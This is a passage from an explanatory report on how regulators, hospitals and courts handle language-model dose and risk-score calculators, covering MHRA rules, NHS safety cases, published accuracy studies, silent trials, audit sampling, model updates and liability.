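The draft would also let manufacturers agree on software changes in advance, with a British approved body reviewing the plan. From about 2028, devices authorized in the United States, Canada or Australia could use a shorter route to the British market. MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that an approved body would review software in class IIa or above that has, for example, a 510(k) clearance. A calculator exempt in the United States would have no clearance to rely on.

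In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended staged authorization, in which new AI models would first run under close supervision, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The commission also called for continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's concern that self-declaration in class I leaves regulators with a limited understanding of many AI products, some of which may need more oversight before use. More oversight of class I products before use would be the most relevant change for dose calculators. The government has not yet responded.

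### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA tests its own rules in the AI Airlock, a program where it works with companies on real products. Four companies took part in the pilot. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) reports that the agency and the companies looked at how to make language models safer through better explanations and fewer errors, and how to monitor products after sale. The pilot included a workshop on hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent information.

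The second phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* found that language-model devices without guardrails start to do things their manufacturers never designed them to do. For example, if a hospital buys a tool that summarizes notes and a doctor asks it for a patient's rivaroxaban dose, the tool will probably answer unless the manufacturer has blocked such requests, even though nobody has tested it for dosing.

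The trials also found that limits for accepting a software update should be based on clinical relevance. For a calculator, this favors counting the patients whose dose would change after an update, rather than the answers that move outside a 5% band. The Airlock involves only a few products, so it is better evidence about how the rules work in practice than about error rates.

### Hazard logs and safety cases in the NHS

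England's National Health Service (NHS) has safety standards for health software, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. A stroke score that falls outside device law because doctors can easily verify it must still meet these standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organization that puts the system into use. Both are mandatory in England under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

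Each side must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, the possible causes, the harm to patients, the safeguards and the remaining risk. For the rivaroxaban calculator, one entry could read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system recommends 20 mg instead of 15 mg |
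| Cause | It used a creatinine result from an earlier admission |
| Possible harm | Serious or fatal bleeding |
| Safeguards | Fixed code rejects old results; the doctor sees the date |
| Evidence | Tests on records with two conflicting results |

The safety case is the argument, backed by this evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer's safety case covers the product in general, while the hospital's covers its own record system, staff and patients. The hospital's could include a hazard that the manufacturer never saw, such as a local laboratory that reports creatinine in different units.

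NHS organizations commonly rate each hazard on a grid of severity and likelihood. Like ISO 14971, the NHS standards set no maximum error rate. "Low" likelihood can mean one error in 1,000 calculations to one assessor and one in 100,000 to another. A safety officer should therefore record the error rate that each likelihood rating represents and the number of test cases that support it. NHS England is reviewing both standards, so a hospital needs to confirm which version a supplier's documents follow.

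### When a general-purpose chatbot calculates a dose

A doctor can also type the woman's details into a general-purpose chatbot whose terms of use say it is not for medical purposes. In the EU and Britain, the chatbot is probably not a medical device, even if its answer is wrong and the doctor acts on it. The Court in Snitem stressed that general-purpose software does not become a device just because it is used in a medical setting. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that whether software is a medical device depends almost entirely on what the company claims it does, not on how it works.

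The MHRA took a similar position in *Large language models and software as a medical device* (2023). A general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. The agency accepted that developers may struggle to meet the requirements for such products, partly because another company may hold the model's documentation, but it refused to exempt them.

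Under the MHRA's guidance on ambient voice products, a "not for diagnosis" disclaimer has no effect if the company's website, sales presentations or advertisements suggest otherwise. In one example, a note-taking product counts as a medical device, despite an on-screen warning, because it has an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses and treatments. In another, a simple summarizer counts as a device only because its maker claims that it guides treatment.

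By the same logic, a chatbot company that advertised dose calculations to doctors would be making a medical claim, whatever its terms of use say. It is less clear whether a company makes such a claim by publishing its model's score on a medical calculation test as part of a healthcare launch, though a regulator could reasonably ask why the company included the score.

The MHRA says that misuse and unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new purpose. But it expects manufacturers to design products that keep to their stated purpose and, like ISO 14971, ranks warnings as the weakest safeguard. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology* describes this expectation as uncontroversial for makers of medical devices but is unsure of its consequences for ambient voice products. If such a product falls outside device law, it has no device manufacturer whom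 the agency could hold to that expectation.

Companies seem to take the distinction seriously when a product is clearly about health. In January 2026, OpenAI held back ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on a user's records, from the UK and the EU while it worked on compliance (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*). The ordinary chatbot remained available in both places and could answer many of the same questions.

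A company that builds a dose calculator on someone else's general-purpose model is the manufacturer of that calculator and has to meet the device rules itself. Similarly, under the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that set up a general chatbot as its official dosing tool could take on those duties.

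### A number, a process or a person

The regimes differ most in how much they rely on a clinician to check the result.

| Rules | Required accuracy | Required process | Role of a person's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Numbers for a few products, such as glucose monitors | FDA review of many devices, none for exempt software | Being able to review the basis can help exempt software |
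| EU Medical Device Regulation | No general figure | Risk management and clinical evaluation; a notified body from class IIa | No exemption |
| EU AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | The manufacturer states its own figure | Risk management and logging | The design must allow oversight |
| British device law | No general figure | Often self-declaration | Easy verification can keep a calculator outside the law |
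| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | No figure | Hazard log and safety case | A clinician oversees the safety work, not each result |

The EU's approach fits the evidence on automation bias better, because it does not exempt a calculator from scrutiny on the assumption that busy doctors will catch its errors. It also costs more, and ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that many healthcare providers delay even low-risk AI tools to avoid legal uncertainty. Delays can also harm patients if the alternative is a doctor who does the calculation by hand or asks an unregulated chatbot.

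The European and British rules set no limit for calculators, so the manufacturer chooses one, and the required process is only as strict as that limit. The notified body, where there is one, decides whether the limit is acceptable. Otherwise, the hospital that buys the product decides.

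## Hospital testing, monitoring and responsibility for errors

To decide whether a calculator is accurate enough, a hospital needs results from its own patients. Unlike published case reports, which doctors write for strangers, hospital letters are for colleagues who know the local abbreviations and can look up missing information. Three studies from 2026 tested language-model calculators on real hospital records. Other researchers studied related tools in live care, where they could see what clinicians did with the output.

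### Calculators on real hospital records

*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the records of 255 heart patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The scores tested were CHA2DS2-VASc, HAS-BLED and EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. Two cardiologists worked out the reference answers independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

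| Source of the score | Agreement on risk category (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model with retrieved literature, then fixed code | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Model with instructions from experts, then fixed code | 0.78 | 0.89 |

(The last column averages points and percentages, so it is useful only for comparing the rows.)

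Working alone, the models got more than 90% of the individual components right. But for EuroSCORE II, which uses a logistic equation, five of the six models gave totals that matched their own listed components in at most 15.8% of cases. A doctor who checked only the components would have missed these mismatches. The models also gave a HAS-BLED point to patients whose high blood pressure was under control, although that point requires a systolic pressure above 160 mmHg.

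The last two rows of the table both use fixed code, so the gap between them probably comes from extraction. The experts' instructions explained, for example, how to recognize diabetes from a blood test when no letter mentions it. Giving the models the original publications was much less effective.

The physicians' scores were often too low, perhaps because busy doctors copied old ones. The scores therefore reflect routine practice better than they reflect what a careful physician can do. Among 142 patients with atrial fibrillation, one version of the system correctly identified 11 who needed an anticoagulant but whose physicians' assessments indicated otherwise. Both the system and the physicians missed two others. The study was retrospective, so it did not affect any patient's treatment.

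Live records would also be harder to read than those in the study, where the researchers corrected scanning errors by hand. The researchers also removed the scores physicians had already written down. In ordinary use, a model might copy an old score instead of calculating a new one.

*Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested automated calculation of two blood-clot risk scores on 200 patients from 20 Chinese hospitals. A language model extracted the items, and fixed rules added them up. For the Padua score, which has 11 items, 99% of items and 96% of risk categories were correct. For the Caprini score, which has nearly 40, 98% of items but only 86% of categories were correct.

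The paper contradicts itself about the nine patients placed in the wrong Padua category. Its text describes eight of them as low-risk patients rated too high, but the sensitivity figures in its results table imply eight high-risk patients rated too low. The table is more plausible because the most common mistake was overlooking reduced mobility, which is worth three of the four points needed for a high-risk rating. If so, most of the errors could have left high-risk patients without preventive treatment.

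*Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (Borcard, Calek and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in Zurich on the diagnosis lists of 200 orthopedic patients. The best model matched the experts' consensus for 78.5% of patients, while pairs of experts matched each other for 84% to 89%. Across the two leading models, with and without written guidelines, accuracy was 98% to 100% for the healthiest quarter of patients and 34% to 56% for the sickest. A hospital that treats mostly very sick patients should therefore expect much lower accuracy than the published 78.5%.

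Arithmetic caused at most 10% of the disagreements. Between 22% and 32% came from lists that were too incomplete for anyone to score, such as kidney disease recorded without a stage. On review, the experts sided with the model in 16% to 33% of the disagreements, depending on the model and prompt. They knew which score was the model's, so they may have favored their own consensus.

### Decision support in live care

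The most detailed evidence from live use comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, comments on the diagnosis and treatment in a visit's notes. Studies of it show how much of a model's advice clinicians accept, although AI Consult is not a calculator.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when the tool used GPT-4o. They found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), six of which involved an unsafe or incorrect dose. In 67 of the 115, the clinicians' final notes reflected the harmful advice at least in part, although they were free to ignore it. In 118 visits, the tool reduced a risk present in the clinician's original notes. Follow-up found no patients injured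 by the harmful advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reported that clinicians using a later version of the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better, in a randomized trial that assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers rated the notes and treatment plans as better with the tool, even though the trial did not clearly show fewer treatment failures, so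 better notes and plans are weak evidence of better outcomes.

In the same trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4%. A hospital therefore has to watch for both correct advice that clinicians ignore and wrong advice that they accept.

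Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. A dose calculator is easier to evaluate, because a hospital can count wrong doses directly. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a design in two Nigerian clinics that would suit such a test. Health workers drafted a plan, saw a model's feedback and could revise the plan. Physicians who examined the same patients compared the two versions without knowing which was which. If doctors entered their own dose before seeing the calculator's, a hospital could count how often the tool corrected an error and how often it introduced one.

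### From local tests to full release

Before anyone uses a calculator, the hospital should test it on a sample of its own records, with extra cases from groups where errors are likely, such as dialysis patients. Each test record should contain only information that was available when the doctor had to decide. Roeschl and colleagues used letters written after the patients' heart procedures, which would not exist yet if a doctor needed the score before the procedure.

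The next stage is a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the system processes data from current patients but clinicians don't see the results. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that a silent trial exposes the system to the real mix of patients and working conditions, which old data may not capture. The trial can also show, for example, that a creatinine result usually arrives an hour after the doctor orders the drug, or that the system would send 80 warnings a day.

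Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model processed 1,052 admissions over six months while the hospital hid its predictions from clinicians. Even if a dose calculator made no errors in that many cases, its error rate could be almost 0.3%. A trial of a rarely used calculator may have to run for much longer, or cover several hospitals.

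If a pharmacist compares the system's doses with the doctors' orders during a silent trial, the hospital has to decide beforehand what the pharmacist should do when the system's dose shows that a doctor's order is wrong, because leaving a patient on a dangerous dose to keep the trial silent would be indefensible.

Researchers have no agreed method for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure. Researchers also use the terms loosely. For example, *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* calls its retrospective comparison of 493 admissions "shadow-mode", another name for a silent trial. The trade magazine mivision reports that CANAIRI, an international project, is writing guidance and wants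 silent trials to become mandatory.

If the calculator performs well enough in silent testing, the hospital can release it to a few users. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that a person approve every action at this stage and that the hospital test its fallback procedure. For a calculator, the fallback could be the conventional web version, which staff must still know how to use.

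A small release shows whether people understand the tool, but it reveals little about rare errors. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a month-long trial in which 28 physicians in Brussels held 482 conversations with a general assistant. If all 482 had been correct dose calculations, the true error rate could still have been 0.6%.

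The hospital should also decide in advance when to switch the calculator off, because without a written limit, staff may dismiss each error as an exception. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in reproductive medicine, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or its performance falls outside set limits. A single tenfold overdose should probably be enough to suspend the calculator.

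### Auditing errors every month

Suppose a hospital's rivaroxaban calculator produces 6,000 results a month. Separate code can recompute all of them in seconds from the inputs in the calculation traces, which should find faults in the arithmetic or the formula version. It won't find a wrong creatinine value, because it starts from the same inputs.

To find extraction errors, the hospital draws a random sample of 300 results. A pharmacist reads each record and writes down the inputs for the calculation without seeing the system's. Code then calculates the dose from the pharmacist's inputs, and two physicians review every case where this dose differs from the system's. The physicians should not know which answer came from the system, since the pharmacist will sometimes be wrong.

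If 1% of results are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A 1% error rate, or 60 wrong doses a month, is the lowest this audit can reliably detect. If the rate is 0.1%, or six wrong doses a month, the audit has only a 26% chance of finding any. Twelve monthly samples total 3,600 cases and raise that chance to 97%, if the system stays the same all year.

The hospital also draws a targeted sample of 100 from the 400 results that seem most dangerous. These could include clearances close to 50 mL/min, records with conflicting creatinine values, and doses that the doctor overrode. For a risk score, the sample should include results where the system treated a missing finding as normal, because Vera Zúñiga found that doing so could put patients in too low a category.

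Suppose the reviewers find two wrong doses in the random sample and six in the targeted one. The random sample gives an estimated error rate of 0.67%, or about 40 wrong doses a month. With only two errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 140 a month. The targeted sample suggests that about 24 of the 400 most dangerous results were wrong. Combining the samples would give 8 errors in 400 reviewed results, or 2%, three times the estimate from the random sample, because the targeted sample was chosen from results where errors were likely.

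Reading all 400 records at five minutes each takes about 33 hours a month, and a small hospital may not be able to spare a pharmacist for that long. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) responded to an FDA request for ideas on measuring AI devices in real use. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. Hospitals that use the same version of a calculator could pool their audits, though each would still have to check its own record system.

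The reviewers should record where each error arose and how much harm it could do, even if the patient was lucky:

| Finding | Step that failed | Possible harm to this patient | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg instead of 15 mg, from last year's creatinine | Input extraction | Serious bleeding | Contact the doctor today and search for other old results |
| Clearance of 43.1 instead of 36.6, because the code omits the factor for women | Formula | None, since the dose is the same | Switch the calculator off |
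| Correct 15 mg on the screen, but the doctor ordered 20 mg | Action | Serious bleeding | Contact the doctor and find out why |

The error in the second row didn't change this patient's dose, but it affects every woman, and some of them will get the wrong dose. How much an error harms one patient is therefore a poor guide to how urgently the hospital should act.

### When the model changes

The provider can replace the model under the same name at any time unless the hospital uses a fixed version. The calculator's developer can also change the instructions it gives the model, and the hospital's laboratory can change a unit or label.

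A prompt change that looks like an improvement can make results worse. When Borcard and colleagues added written guidelines to the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 72% to 78.5%, but GPT-5's fell from 74.5% to 69.5%. Both differences may be due to chance, but a developer who tested the new prompt on one model could not assume it would have the same effect on the other.

A contract that locks in the model version should also require notice of changes, since providers eventually retire old models. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, but has to maintain it.

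Before each change, the developer or the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same set of test records. The comparison has to list every patient whose dose or risk group changed, because overall accuracy stays the same if an update corrects ten cases in 1,000 but gets ten others wrong. The set also has to be large. If an update introduces an error that affects one patient in 1,000, a set of 1,000 records has only a 63% chance of including such a patient.

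Some faults will appear only after release, so the hospital needs to be able to return to the old version quickly, which is called a rollback. This requires the old model, instructions and code to be available together. The hospital also needs to use the version numbers in the calculation traces to find patients who have already received a wrong dose.

An update also weakens the evidence from earlier audits. If the model changes in July, a hospital can infer little from six months of clean samples about how often the new version misreads a record. There is little research on how hospitals handle this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire clinical models in routine practice.

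### Incident reports and what they miss

An audit covers only a sample of cases, so hospitals also rely on staff to report errors. In the United States, device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They may report other malfunctions voluntarily. EU manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities. In Britain, anyone can report a device problem through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

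Reporting duties apply to medical devices. The manufacturer of a calculator exempt from US device law has no duty to report errors, and neither does the supplier of a general-purpose chatbot. A hospital can close part of this gap by requiring its suppliers to report all serious errors, whatever the product's legal status.

A harder problem is that nobody may recognize the error. If the 78-year-old woman bled three weeks after starting 20 mg of rivaroxaban, her doctors would probably assume the bleeding was a known side effect of the drug. They would suspect the calculator only if someone rechecked the dose. The QRISK2 fault may have gone unnoticed for a similar reason, since a slightly wrong risk score looks like a correct one.

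Staff tend not to report errors they catch in time, though these can alert a hospital to a problem before it harms a patient. A button next to the result could send the calculation trace, the version number and the doctor's correction to the safety team. If the doctor used an ordinary chatbot in a browser, the hospital may have no record of the question or the answer.

### Who answers for a wrong result

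In most US states, a patient can sue a doctor whose care fell below the professional standard, a hospital that was negligent, and the maker of a defective product. More than one can be liable for the same injury. Courts have not always treated software as a product, so claims against developers are less certain. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software. Under it, a patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

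Vaidya reported in October 2026 that provider groups want developers to be responsible, since developers can best evaluate their own devices. This is largely true of calculators. The developer chooses the model, writes the instructions and the code, and can test them on thousands of records, while a doctor sees one result at a time. But only the hospital can see that its laboratory has changed its units.

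Industry puts more weight on the people who use the tools. In its comments to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both model developers and health systems, asked for rules centered on patient safety, clinician oversight and practical feasibility. But clinician oversight is a weak basis for assigning blame, because doctors and students in the experiments on automation bias often accepted wrong advice. Making doctors liable does not help them notice a wrong dose that looks normal.

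The AMA takes a middle position. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that a November issue brief from the association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations separate responsibilities and holds each accountable for its part. This is the most workable of the three positions, but it depends on being able to tell whose part failed:

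| Cause of the wrong dose | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The code omits the factor for women | Developer |
| A new model version misreads dates, and nobody tested it | Developer, or the hospital if it installed the update |
| The laboratory changed its units without telling anyone | Hospital |
| The screen warned that the creatinine was a year old, and the doctor ignored it | Doctor |
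| The doctor used a public chatbot against hospital policy | Doctor |

The table assigns responsibility for each error to whoever has practical control over its source, but a court could divide the blame differently. For most of these errors, the calculation trace and the version history would be the main evidence, so a purchase contract should give the hospital access to both. The contract also should not let the developer shift the cost of its own coding errors onto the hospital.

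Professional bodies have mostly issued general advice. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for how they use AI and can be held accountable for harm. On this view, a doctor who relies on a calculator should be ready to explain why. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists wants pharmacists to help choose, validate and monitor AI tools that affect medication.

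The most relevant guidance for hospitals is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published it with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It calls for formal oversight of AI tools, continued monitoring after launch and confidential reporting of safety events. It covers all kinds of clinical AI, so each hospital still has to decide how many calculations to audit and how many wrong doses are too many.
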